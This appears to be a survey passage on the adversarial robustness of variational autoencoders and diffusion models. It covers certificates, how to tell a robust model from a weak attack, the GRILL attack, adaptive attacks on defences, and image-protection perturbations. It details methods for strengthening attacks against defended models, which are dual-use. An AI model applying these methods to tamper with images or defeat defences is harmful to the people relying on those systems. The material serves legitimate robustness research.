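A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so it limits the damage a perturbation can do. If the encoder's constant is b and the decoder's is a, then without random noise a perturbation δ can change the output by at most ab‖δ‖. On a graph of output damage against distortion, this bound is a straight line, and every attack falls on or below it. In a targeted attack, the mismatch with the target cannot fall by more than ab per unit of distortion.

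Barrett and colleagues extended this guarantee to VAEs with random codes. They fixed the encoder's standard deviations, a list of numbers σ, in advance. With probability greater than p, the output then stays within r of the original output for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

√((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

For r = 4, a = 2, b = 1, ‖σ‖ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this bound is √(0.5 × 4 − 1) = 1. Halving the decoder's constant a raises it to √7 ≈ 2.65, while halving the encoder's constant b raises it only to 2. If the required probability p is 0.9, the quantity under the root is negative and the formula guarantees nothing. Barrett and colleagues derived a second bound from a different inequality, and the guarantee is the larger of the two.

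More noise enlarges the margin in Camuto and colleagues' formula but shrinks it in Barrett and colleagues'. Camuto and colleagues assume a worst-case decoder whose output can change abruptly, and only the noise softens the change. Barrett and colleagues already limit how abruptly the decoder can change, so noise only adds random variation that uses up part of the tolerance. In their experiments, the noise level mattered much less than the Lipschitz constants.

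They enforced the constants by adjusting each layer's weights so that the layer could not stretch distances, then multiplying its output by a fixed factor. For a three-layer network with a constant of 5, that factor is the cube root of 5, about 1.71. They also replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and does not stretch distances either. The builder therefore knows the guarantee before training starts, whereas the margin of Camuto and colleagues requires measurements on the trained model for each picture.

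Barrett and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every margin they estimated by attack was larger than the guaranteed one, as it should be, and often much larger. On MNIST, the constrained VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE, and the margins grew as the constants shrank.

The useful constants were between about 5 and 10 for each network. Smaller constants made reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the models about as easy to attack as standard VAEs. Even within this range, a larger margin came with worse reconstructions. The constraint also spread the codes more widely than the prior, which makes it harder to generate new pictures from random codes. A heavier KL penalty reduced this problem.

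These constants give weak guarantees. With a = b = 5, r = 8, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the formula covers perturbations with a norm of up to 0.22, while the attacks Barrett and colleagues used to demonstrate their model could have a norm of up to 3. An autoencoder that reproduces both the kitten and the bank request must keep the two outputs about as far apart as the inputs, so ab cannot be much below 1. With ab = 1, the guarantee would rule out any AUDDC below 0.5 for an autoencoder that reconstructs perfectly and adds no noise. With ab = 25, the guaranteed line reaches the target after 4% of the distance between the pictures.

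### Attacks and certificates

An attack gives a lower bound on how much damage a given distortion can do, and a certificate, such as a Lipschitz guarantee, gives an upper bound. The true damage curve lies between the two. A wide gap may mean that the attack was weak, the certificate was loose, or both.

Certificates that multiply the Lipschitz constants of separate layers are often pessimistic, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return the original numbers, so their true constant is 1.

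Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, used ranges of values instead of Lipschitz constants. Their training method, CIVET, works as follows:

1. Replace each pixel by the range of values that the budget allows, and compute the ranges of means and standard deviations that the encoder could output.
2. Find a box in the latent space that contains the random code with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for every picture within the budget. If a mean could lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation is at most 0.1, the 95% range for a one-number code is about 0.74 to 1.26.
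3. Pass the box through the decoder and compute an upper limit on the reconstruction error.
4. Train both networks to lower this limit.

Training combines the limits for several probabilities. Xu and colleagues compared the method with standard training and with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures. The table gives the mean squared error without an attack, under the stronger of two attacks, and at the certified limit.

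| Dataset and L∞ budget | Training | No attack | Stronger attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

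On MNIST, adversarial training works almost as well as CIVET against the attacks tested, but its certified limit is more than six times its error under attack, so a better attack might do much more damage. CIVET's certified limit is only slightly above its error under attack, so the true worst case must be close to the measured error.

On both datasets, the certified limit on CIVET's error is below the error that an attack has already caused in the adversarially trained model. A stronger attack therefore could not reverse the ranking of the two methods in these tests, except on the 5% of random outputs that the certificate does not cover.

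On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with CIVET to obtain its guarantee raised the error without an attack by about 50% over standard training and took 296 minutes instead of 45. A Lipschitz-constrained VAE took 73 minutes, but its error without an attack (0.0112) and its certified limit (0.0267) were both higher than CIVET's. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the Lipschitz model had a slightly lower certified limit than CIVET, at 0.0486 against 0.0507. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Lipschitz model, because Barrett and colleagues designed it for L2 perturbations and these budgets use the L∞ norm.

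A certificate can also be wrong because of a bug in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier for classifiers that declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for estimating how much a layer stretches distances approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the guaranteed distance too large. An attack that succeeds within a certified distance reveals an error in the certificate, so it is worth running attacks on certified models too.

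### Certificates for larger generative models

The VAEs in these experiments are small, and the methods do not extend easily to current image generators. Many of these generators use attention layers, which multiply their input by weights that depend on that same input, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, a network built around attention, with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional models.

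Adversarial training is easier to apply at this scale. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) uses it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion's VAE on 100,000 pictures, with attacks of up to 8/255. Adversarial training can make the encoder harder to attack but provides no certificate.

Randomised smoothing can certify a model without examining its layers. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results, usually by a vote between classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to models that answer questions about pictures. It sorts the generated answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The certificate covers the class of the answer but does not limit how much the wording could change within that class, which is the kind of gradual change that a trade-off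 curve measures.

For a continuous output, the evaluator can average the results instead of taking a vote. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) derives a guaranteed distance of

s√ln(1 + r²/C),

where s is the standard deviation of the added noise, r is the allowed change in the average output, and C limits the variance of the output under that noise. If r² equals C, the guaranteed distance is about 0.83s. Using this for an autoencoder would mean averaging many noisy reconstructions, which would probably blur the picture.

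For text-to-image diffusion models, *Cert-LAS* (2026) offers a certificate for whether a watermark identifying the model's owner survives changes to the model's weights. This does not limit what an attacker could achieve with a doctored picture.

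## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

Large image generators do not yet have useful robustness certificates, so evaluators have to judge these models by attacking them. In a targeted attack, a better optimiser might have brought the output closer to the target with the same distortion, so the true curve lies on or below the measured one. A weak optimiser therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

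Classifier defences have often seemed robust only because the attacks used to test them were weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits set by the original papers. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), most proposed defences eventually failed against stronger attacks.

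### Shapes that a true curve cannot have

Some attack failures are visible in the damage curve. Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the greatest possible damage can never fall as ε rises. A dip in the curve means the optimiser missed a perturbation it had already found at a smaller budget. Starting each attack from the previous budget's result removes such dips. In a sweep over the penalty weight, the same failure produces a point with more distortion than its neighbour and a worse match to the target.

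An evaluator can also check the high-distortion end of the curve. With enough distortion, an attacker can submit the target picture itself, so the mismatch in a targeted attack must fall to the error in the model's own reconstruction of the target. A real hinge lies at that level. If the curve flattens well above it, the attack has stalled. To test for this, the evaluator can start a second attack at the target picture and let the penalty pull it back towards the original. If the second attack gives a lower mismatch at the same distortion, the first was too weak.

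Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack on a classifier. Two correspond to the shapes above: success does not rise with the budget, and success stays below 100% even with unlimited distortion. The other three are that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, and random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

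An evaluation can show none of these signs and still be too weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case. They focus on defences that add random noise inside the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly warns that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass its own, longer checklist.

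### Random noise as a control

The easiest check is to add random noise of the same norm as the perturbation and plot its effect on the same graph as the attack's. If the noise does as much damage as the attack, optimising the perturbation has achieved nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least 10,000 random draws for each image.

However, even a weak attack can beat random noise, because a random perturbation is spread over all directions. Suppose a model for 784-pixel digits responds to changes in only one direction. A random perturbation of norm 1 typically has a component of about 1/√784, or 0.036, in that direction, and the best of 10,000 draws reaches about 0.14. An attack of the same norm with a component of 0.2 would beat them all but do only a fifth of the damage of the best possible perturbation.

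### More starts and more steps

A gradient-based optimiser can reach different results from different starting points. Kuzina and colleagues noticed this with adversarial inputs, so they computed six perturbations for each image in their untargeted attacks.

A real attacker would keep the best result for each picture, so averaging over the starts understates the danger. Suppose one start damages picture A by 10 and picture B by 2, while another does the reverse. The average damage is 6 for each start, but an attacker who tries both achieves 10 on each picture. If results vary widely between starts at the same budget, the evaluator needs more starts.

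The range of initial perturbations also has to be clear. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues state that they drew theirs from between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸, which is probably a misprint. Taken literally, with their limits on pixel values, that range would start almost every attack from a white picture.

To check whether the attack ran for enough steps, the evaluator doubles the number and draws the curve again. If the curve moves, the first attack had not finished. If it doesn't move, the result is less conclusive, because an optimiser that is stuck also makes no progress with twice as many steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence.

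### A second objective

A wide gap between the latent and output curves, as with DRAW's scores of 95 and 47, suggests that at least one of the attacks was much weaker than the best possible attack. For each pair of pictures and each level of distortion, the evaluator should keep whichever result is closer to the target.

An attack's strength can also depend on the distance used in its objective. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* compares four ways of measuring the difference between two codes: the L2 distance between their means, the KL divergence in each direction, and the average of the two divergences. None of them consistently produced the strongest attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

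### Averaging over the model's randomness

If a VAE decodes a random sample of the code, the gradient is random as well. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The gradient from a single sample then has the wrong sign 42% of the time, which makes the attacker change the pixel in the wrong direction. The average over 100 samples has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients in this way at every step of their attacks on randomised defences.

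An attack can also overfit its perturbation to the random numbers used during optimisation. The damage then looks large at first but shrinks on fresh samples, so the final measurement needs new random numbers. It also helps to repeat the attack with the random numbers held constant. If the attack succeeds only in this easier setting, the randomness is probably hindering the optimiser.

### Attacking the defence as well

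When a model has a defence, the attacker should optimise against the complete system. Running an existing attack with its usual settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings on older models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defences, looking for possible weaknesses in each defence's paper and source code and then designing attacks to exploit them.

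Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that rounds pixel values. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter normally when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the filter changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat the filter's derivative as 1.

A weak test of a defence produces a large gap between the curves of the defended and undefended models. If an adaptive attack closes most of the gap, the defence mainly hindered the original attack.

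### How gradients fade inside an autoencoder

The most detailed example for autoencoders is GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers), an attack that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues first posted in 2025. They traced stalled optimisation to layers that shrink some changes almost to zero, and GRILL addresses this problem.

A layer's weight matrix stretches or shrinks its input by different factors in different directions. These factors are the matrix's singular values, and backpropagation scales the gradient by the same factors. If the singular values are 10 and 0.001, a gradient of size 1 becomes 10 in one direction and 0.001 in the other. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here 10,000, is the condition number, and a layer with a very large condition number is ill-conditioned. If three such layers shrink the same part of the gradient, a billionth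 of it is left.

A direction with a small singular value may still be useful to an attacker. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current picture, and moving further in a direction that barely affects the output at first may lead to a point where the output changes sharply. An optimiser is unlikely to reach that point because it has almost no gradient to follow.

GRILL maximises a product:

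output damage × (change after layer 1 + change after layer 2 + …),

where each change is the distance between the layer's responses to the doctored picture and to the original. Write D for the output damage and S for the sum. By the product rule, the gradient of DS is

S × (gradient of D) + D × (gradient of S).

Suppose D is 0.2 and S is 5, and that for one pixel the gradient of D has shrunk to 0.0001 while the gradient of S is 3. An ordinary output attack uses only the gradient of D, which is 0.0001. GRILL uses 5 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 3, or about 0.6, because the early layers still supply a gradient. With no perturbation, D and S are both zero, which makes GRILL's gradient zero too, so the attack has to start from small random noise.

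### What GRILL found

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders: NVAE, DiffAE, a β-VAE, a VAE that penalises statistical dependence between the numbers in its code (TC-VAE), and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. For each model and budget, they looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every picture. The table compares GRILL with the strongest standard attack on each model.

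| Model | L∞ budgets | Ill-conditioning | Extra output damage from GRILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 0.025–0.05 | Severe, in many layers | 38% to 57% |
| DiffAE | 0.21–0.30 | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 14% to 16% |
| TC-VAE | 0.04–0.07 | Mild | Up to 13% |
| β-VAE | 0.04–0.07 | Mild | About none |
| MAE | 0.05–0.09 | Mild | About none |

An evaluator using only the standard attacks would have substantially overestimated NVAE's robustness. Running those attacks for longer would probably not have revealed the error, because the damage they caused on NVAE and DiffAE levelled off early, while the damage from GRILL rose much higher. GRILL needed no extra computation per step on these two models.

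On NVAE and DiffAE, GRILL used only the encoder, like the standard latent attack, so the change in the final code presumably replaced output damage in the product. The comparison on these models did not include an output attack, so it is unclear how much of GRILL's advantage would remain against one.

The experiments partly support the explanation based on fading gradients. GRILL's gradients were larger and more widely spread than those of the standard attacks, which clustered near zero. GRILL also gained most on the model with the most ill-conditioned layers. But it gained almost as much on TC-VAE, which has no severely ill-conditioned layer, as on DiffAE. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues conclude that the method must also have some other benefit.

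They also tested a version that maximised only the sum of the layer changes. It was weaker than GRILL on both NVAE and DiffAE, so multiplying by the damage helps, though it is less clear why. If the gradient of the damage has vanished completely, the multiplier changes only the length of the remaining gradient, not its direction, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels out a constant change in length. The benefit may come from what is left of the damage gradient, or from giving more weight to batches of pictures that the perturbation already damages.

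Measured curves are also least trustworthy at small perturbation budgets. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose small budgets for their published example outputs because standard attacks did comparable damage at larger ones. A weak attack may do almost nothing at small budgets and then catch up, making the model seem robust to small perturbations when a stronger attack would succeed. These are the perturbations people are least likely to notice. On DiffAE, though, GRILL did more damage than the standard attacks across the whole range of budgets.

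### The dispute over β-VAEs and hierarchical VAEs

Researchers can also disagree about a model's robustness because they measure success in different places. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that a VAE with very little encoder noise can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes decode to unrelated pictures. A small change to the code can then change the output completely. To smooth out the codes, they penalised total correlation, which measures how far the numbers in a code are from being statistically independent. This harmed reconstructions less than the heavier KL penalty of a β-VAE.

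Willetts and colleagues then built the Seatbelt-VAE, a hierarchical VAE whose code has several layers. The decoder receives all the layers, and the penalty applies to the top one. In an earlier design, the decoder received only the bottom layer, and the penalty brought no comparable gain in robustness. They suspect this was because an attacker had to manipulate only that layer.

For each dataset, the researchers attacked ten pairs of pictures, using 50 weights for the distortion penalty, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. Their latent attack minimised the KL divergence from the target's code, summed over all layers, plus the weighted distortion. For chairs and 3D faces, the strongest total correlation penalty raised the final attack loss by a factor of about 10⁷. Yet the negative log-likelihood of the target, which measures how poorly the output matches it, only doubled. If the decoder's likelihood is Gaussian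 with a fixed spread, as their settings suggest, the typical distance between output and target grew by at most about 41%.

The loss can grow this much because KL divergence depends on the scale of the encoder's noise. Making both standard deviations a thousand times smaller multiplies the divergence contributed by the same gap between their means by a million. The reported loss is also an average over all 50 weights. At the largest weights the attack barely changes the picture, so the loss mainly reflects how far apart the two codes were before the attack.

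At the smallest weights, about a millionth, the attacker could submit the target picture itself and bring the loss close to zero on any model. Willetts and colleagues say that the Seatbelt-VAE was so robust that the optimiser "never drifts far from the initial input". If that was also true at these weights, the optimiser failed to find an almost perfect solution.

Other results from the same study support the Seatbelt-VAE. Under attack, a classifier correctly read 57% of SVHN digits from its latent code, compared with 15% for an ordinary VAE. Willetts and colleagues also checked whether single-layer models with the penalty resisted attacks only because they reconstructed everything badly. Under latent attacks, the distance from the target grew faster than the ordinary reconstruction error, which suggests that poor reconstruction was not the only reason. The pattern was much less clear under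 output attacks.

Kuzina and colleagues were more pessimistic about β-VAEs in 2021. On Fashion-MNIST, raising β reduced how far an attack moved the code, so the encoder seemed more robust. But the altered images still looked like the originals, and their reconstructions were closer to the target than to the original.

A larger β pulls all codes towards the prior and therefore towards one another. Suppose the codes of a shoe and a shirt are 10 apart in one model and 2 apart in another. An attack that turns the shoe completely into a shirt moves the code by 10 in the first model and by 2 in the second. The receiver gets a shirt in both cases, yet the second model appears five times as robust when measured by latent distance.

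Kuzina and colleagues measured latent distance from the original's code, so a small distance counts as robustness in this test. Willetts and colleagues measured it from the target's code, so for them a large distance counts as robustness. Rescaling the codes can therefore improve a model's result on either measure without making its output any harder to attack.

Kuzina and colleagues found the same conflict in NVAE, which is also hierarchical. They attacked only the top layers of its code, assuming that lower layers hold fine details of little use to an attacker. The table gives their average results on faces, with similarity measured by MS-SSIM.

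| Measure | Top layer attacked | Top 2 layers | Top 4 layers | Top 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of doctored input to original | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of output to original's reconstruction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of output to target's reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Latent distance from original | 270 | 281 | 328 | 803 |

The attack on eight layers was by far the strongest when measured by latent distance, but the weakest when measured by output similarity. Part of the increase in latent distance may come from adding up more layers. The two rows on output similarity are the relevant ones for a receiver who sees only the picture.

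These attacks show that a hierarchical code alone does not protect a model. They do not refute the result for the Seatbelt-VAE, because NVAE lacks the Seatbelt-VAE's total correlation penalty. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, by the same team, found that the penalty alone was also unreliable on single-layer VAEs. Under an L∞ budget of 0.2, it raised the similarity between the attacked and unattacked reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.46 on MNIST but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.42 on Fashion-MNIST.

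The attacks on β-VAEs are also consistent with the theory that more encoder noise enlarges the safe margin. If a higher β doubles the margin from 0.2 to 0.4, an attack with a perturbation of size 1 can still succeed against both models.

### A defence that corrects the code

The team's 2022 paper also proposes a defence that leaves the VAE itself unchanged. It relies on the fact that a doctored kitten still looks like a kitten. The attack has given the picture a code that decodes to something else, so that code is a poor explanation of the picture. The defender searches for a better one:

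1. Encode the doctored picture and use the result as a starting code.
2. Give the code a random push and move it in small steps, using the gradient to steer towards more probable codes. A code is probable if it decodes to something close to the doctored picture and is also likely under the prior.
3. Accept or reject the new code by a random rule that favours probable codes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then decode the final code.

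This is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain sampling in which each random move depends only on the current position. In the kitten scenario, the sender would have to run it because the receiver never sees the doctored picture.

To test the defence, the team attacked 50 pictures from each dataset, with ten starts per picture and 50 steps per attack. The table shows how similar the reconstructions of the attacked and unattacked pictures are, so higher values mean less damage.

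| Dataset | L∞ budget | VAE alone | VAE with corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The correction also reduced the ordinary reconstruction error, but it made the codes less useful for classification. On unattacked coloured digits, the accuracy of a classifier reading the code fell from 100% to 42%. With 1,000 repetitions, the defence also increased NVAE's time per picture from 0.4 to 63 seconds.

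In these tests the attacker did not know about the defence. The team considered this reasonable because the correction needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But an attacker can get the decoder if the image generator uses a public VAE.

The team ran one attack that took the correction into account. It failed at small budgets, and at very large budgets it succeeded by visibly turning one digit into another. They explain that the chain could take a different path after every gradient step, which made it hard to learn a perturbation. Averaging gradients over many random runs is meant to solve this problem, but the objective in their paper compares single samples. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that long chains of computation can make gradients vanish. The attack's failure at small budgets was therefore weak evidence for the defence, and the team left more sophisticated adaptive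 attacks to future work.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later ran a stronger test, in which they included the correction in the system under attack and optimised both GRILL and the strongest standard attack against it. GRILL did up to 102% more damage than the standard attack on NVAE, 78% on the β-VAE, 35% on TC-VAE and 15% on DiffAE. It had no advantage on the masked autoencoder, where the defence was less effective.

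The defence still helped, since adaptive attacks did less damage overall than attacks on the undefended models. But the standard attack exaggerated this benefit, understating the remaining damage on NVAE by a factor of up to about two. The β-VAE result is more surprising, because GRILL had shown almost no advantage on that model without the defence. A standard attack that is adequate for an undefended model can therefore be far too weak once someone adds a defence.

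## Perturbation budgets for protecting images from diffusion models

In the kitten scenario, the attacker alters the picture. People can also perturb their own pictures before posting them, so that anyone who feeds them to a diffusion model gets a poor result. The optimisation is the same, since a small change to the input still has to cause a large change in the output, but here the picture's owner wants the damage and an imitator tries to prevent it.

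Imitators use other people's pictures in two main ways. In editing, they give a diffusion model a picture and a prompt. A common method, SDEdit, adds random noise to the picture, which the model then removes, guided by the prompt. In personalisation, they retrain the model on a few photographs of a person or a few works by an artist, and can then generate that face or style in new images. DreamBooth is a widely used personalisation method, and LoRA reduces the computation needed for retraining by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

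An image's owner usually knows less than an attacker who has a copy of the model. The owner has to guess which diffusion model an imitator will use, and cannot change the image once the imitator has downloaded it.

### Where the perturbation acts

The image's owner can target a latent diffusion model's encoder, pushing the image's latent code towards a decoy or away from its original position, as in the latent attacks on autoencoders. The owner can also target the denoising network, either increasing its noise-prediction error or disturbing particular internal features.

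The first tools, from 2023, used the first two options. According to *VOID*, Glaze moves the code towards a decoy, AdvDM changes the denoising network's predictions, and PhotoGuard and Mist can use either loss or both.

Newer methods target a smaller part of the model. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that raises the denoising error while retraining only the network's middle block, whose features (the h-space) hold the broad content of a picture. A variant that needs less computation retrains only the weights in that block that connect the picture with the prompt.

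In *RotGuard*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) change the angles between feature vectors in the network's attention layers, where the generated picture draws on the reference photograph. A face stayed recognisable when they rotated all these vectors together, but became much less recognisable when they rotated each one separately.

*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) protects photographs from models that turn them into videos. In these models, every frame draws on the photograph through attention. The method adds a perturbation that weakens this link and strengthens the links between frames. On the video model CogVideoX, the perturbation cut the share of attention going to the photograph from 8.7% to 1.5%.

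Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, return to targeting encoders. They perturb a picture so that its features resemble those of a busy pattern, such as stripes, in the encoders of several models at once. A single perturbation then works against both Stable Diffusion and StarGAN, a face editor that does not use diffusion.

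### Is the encoder the weak point?

The broadest comparison is in *VOID*, which tested 24 earlier protections on five datasets, all with a budget of 8/255. It measured damage by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image recognition network extracts from two sets of pictures. A higher FID means more damage.

| Protection | Point of attack | FID, personalisation | FID, editing |
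|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 22 | 6 |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder, denoising network or both | 32 | 23 |
| AdvDM | Denoising network | 53 | 40 |
| Glaze | Encoder | 139 | 49 |
| Mist | Encoder, denoising network or both | 143 | 48 |
| Smooth | Denoising network | 66 | 161 |
| VOID | Encoder's standard deviation and the prompt's influence | 405 | 326 |

Among the older methods, Glaze protected images better against personalisation, while Smooth, a later relative of AdvDM, protected them better against editing. Neither the encoder nor the denoising network was more vulnerable in both tasks. PhotoGuard did only modestly better than random noise.

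*VOID* argues that earlier attacks on the encoder targeted the wrong output. Across five encoders, it estimates that the mean μ changes by 0.63 to 0.88 times as much as the image, and the standard deviation σ by 3.9 to 12.8 times as much. The method therefore increases σ so that sampling fills the latent code with noise. It also weakens the prompt's influence on denoising.

Even with a factor below 1, the mean can still be poorly protected. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 512 by 512 picture has 48 times as many values as its code. If the factors refer to L2 norms, as is usual, the estimate of 0.67 for this encoder still allows each number in the code to change by nearly five times as much as a typical pixel value does.

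The case for attacking σ is stronger. Attacking σ alone produced an average FID of 366, compared with 344 for the complete method, which hides its perturbation better. However, Camuto and colleagues had found that attacks through the mean did far more damage than attacks through σ in small VAEs. One possible reason for the difference is that the encoders of image generators have only a slight KL penalty, which does little to constrain σ.

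An imitator could respond by using μ as the code instead of drawing the code at random. This would remove the direct effect of a larger σ, though the perturbation may also shift μ. The tests in *VOID* do not include this simple countermeasure.

Xiong and colleagues retested VOID and found much weaker protection. They used three face recognition networks to measure how similar the generated faces were to the real person. VOID lowered this similarity only from 0.564 to 0.506 for IP-Adapter and from 0.636 to 0.609 for DreamBooth. The IP-Adapter result is understandable, because IP-Adapter reads the reference photograph with a separate image recognition encoder instead of the VAE. DreamBooth does use the VAE, so its result is harder to reconcile with the FID of 222 that *VOID* reports for DreamBooth. Xiong's team was testing a competitor to its own method, and the two papers used different datasets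 and measures.

The effect of their own method also depends on the imitator's model. Attacking an encoder works best when that model relies heavily on it. Disturbing the features of two image recognition encoders accounted for 83% of the method's effect on IP-Adapter but only 24% of its effect on InfiniteYou, a personalisation method built on a different kind of network. In Lee and colleagues' tests on video models, EditShield, which attacks the VAE's code, lowered the similarity between the photograph and the video frames from 89 to 86 on CogVideoX, but from 81 to 70 on LTX-Video.

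### What a larger budget buys

The table gives the main results at different L∞ budgets. Xiong and colleagues also tried 4/255 and 16/255 but plotted those results without giving the numbers. Arrows show whether a higher or lower value means more damage. For VOID, the no-protection column gives the FID with random noise, and the SSIM is an average over its datasets.

| Study and task | Pictures | Output measure | No protection | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | SSIM of protected picture |
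|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SDEdit | Not stated | MS-SSIM ↓ | 0.852 | 0.646 | 0.583 | 0.481 | 0.405 | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, StarGAN | Not stated | MS-SSIM ↓ | 0.999 | 0.592 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.291 | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues, DreamBooth with LoRA | 200 | CLIP-IQA ↑ | 21.3 | – | 31.8 | 40.0 | 48.4 | 0.986 at 4/255 |
| *VOID*, SDEdit | Not stated | FID ↑ | 7 | – | – | 299 | 338 | 0.888 at 8/255 |
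| *VOID*, full retraining | Not stated | FID ↑ | 40 | – | – | 417 | 481 | 0.888 at 8/255 |
| Xiong and colleagues, IP-Adapter | 300 | Face similarity ↓ | 0.564 | – | – | 0.244 | – | 0.886 at 8/255 |
| Lee and colleagues, CogVideoX | 100 | Similarity to photograph ↓ | 89.2 | – | – | 65.5 | – | 0.848 at 8/255 |

CLIP-IQA is an automatic quality score, and Xu and colleagues treat higher values as worse. The row for their attack uses the variant that needs less compute. Their budget table lists 29.5 for this variant at 4/255, but their main table gives that figure for a different personalisation method. The row therefore uses the main table's figure for DreamBooth with LoRA.

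The gains clearly level off only for SDEdit in the first row. Each additional 1/255 lowers the similarity by 0.103 up to a budget of 2/255, then by 0.031 up to 4/255, 0.026 up to 8/255 and 0.010 up to 16/255. For StarGAN, the reductions are 0.204, 0.019, 0.032 and 0.017, so the damage grows faster between 4/255 and 8/255 than between 2/255 and 4/255.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from very small changes. At 2/255, their perturbation has 58% of the effect it has at 16/255 on StarGAN, and 46% on SDEdit. Since they tested nothing smaller, it is unclear whether the effect grows steadily below 2/255 or appears suddenly.

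In the h-space experiments by Xu and colleagues, each doubling of the perturbation budget, starting from 4/255, adds about eight points. The gain per unit of budget is therefore about half as large between 8/255 and 16/255 as between 4/255 and 8/255.

In one case from the video experiments, the effect did not level off as the budget grew. AdvPaint, an older method that disturbs attention features, lowered the similarity to the photograph on the model OpenSora from 87.3 to 66.8 at 6/255 and to 58.8 at 8/255. The drop averaged 3.4 points per 1/255 up to 6/255 and 4.0 points per 1/255 between 6/255 and 8/255.

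The choice of method can matter more than the budget. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased VOID's FID by 13% for editing and 16% for retraining. It increased Smooth's FID by 55% and 89%, but only to 188 and 154, well below VOID's scores at 8/255. An owner can also improve protection without increasing the budget by optimising against more than one model. When VOID used two versions of Stable Diffusion instead of one, its FID for editing on two other models rose from 307 to 363 at 8/255.

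### Why most studies settle on 4/255 or 8/255

Early methods used much larger budgets. According to Xu and colleagues, AdvDM used 32/255 and a later method, CAAT, used about 25/255, and people can easily see the noise at those sizes. Xu and colleagues chose 4/255, following a method called ACE, because they could hardly see the change at that size, while above 8/255 it became more noticeable.

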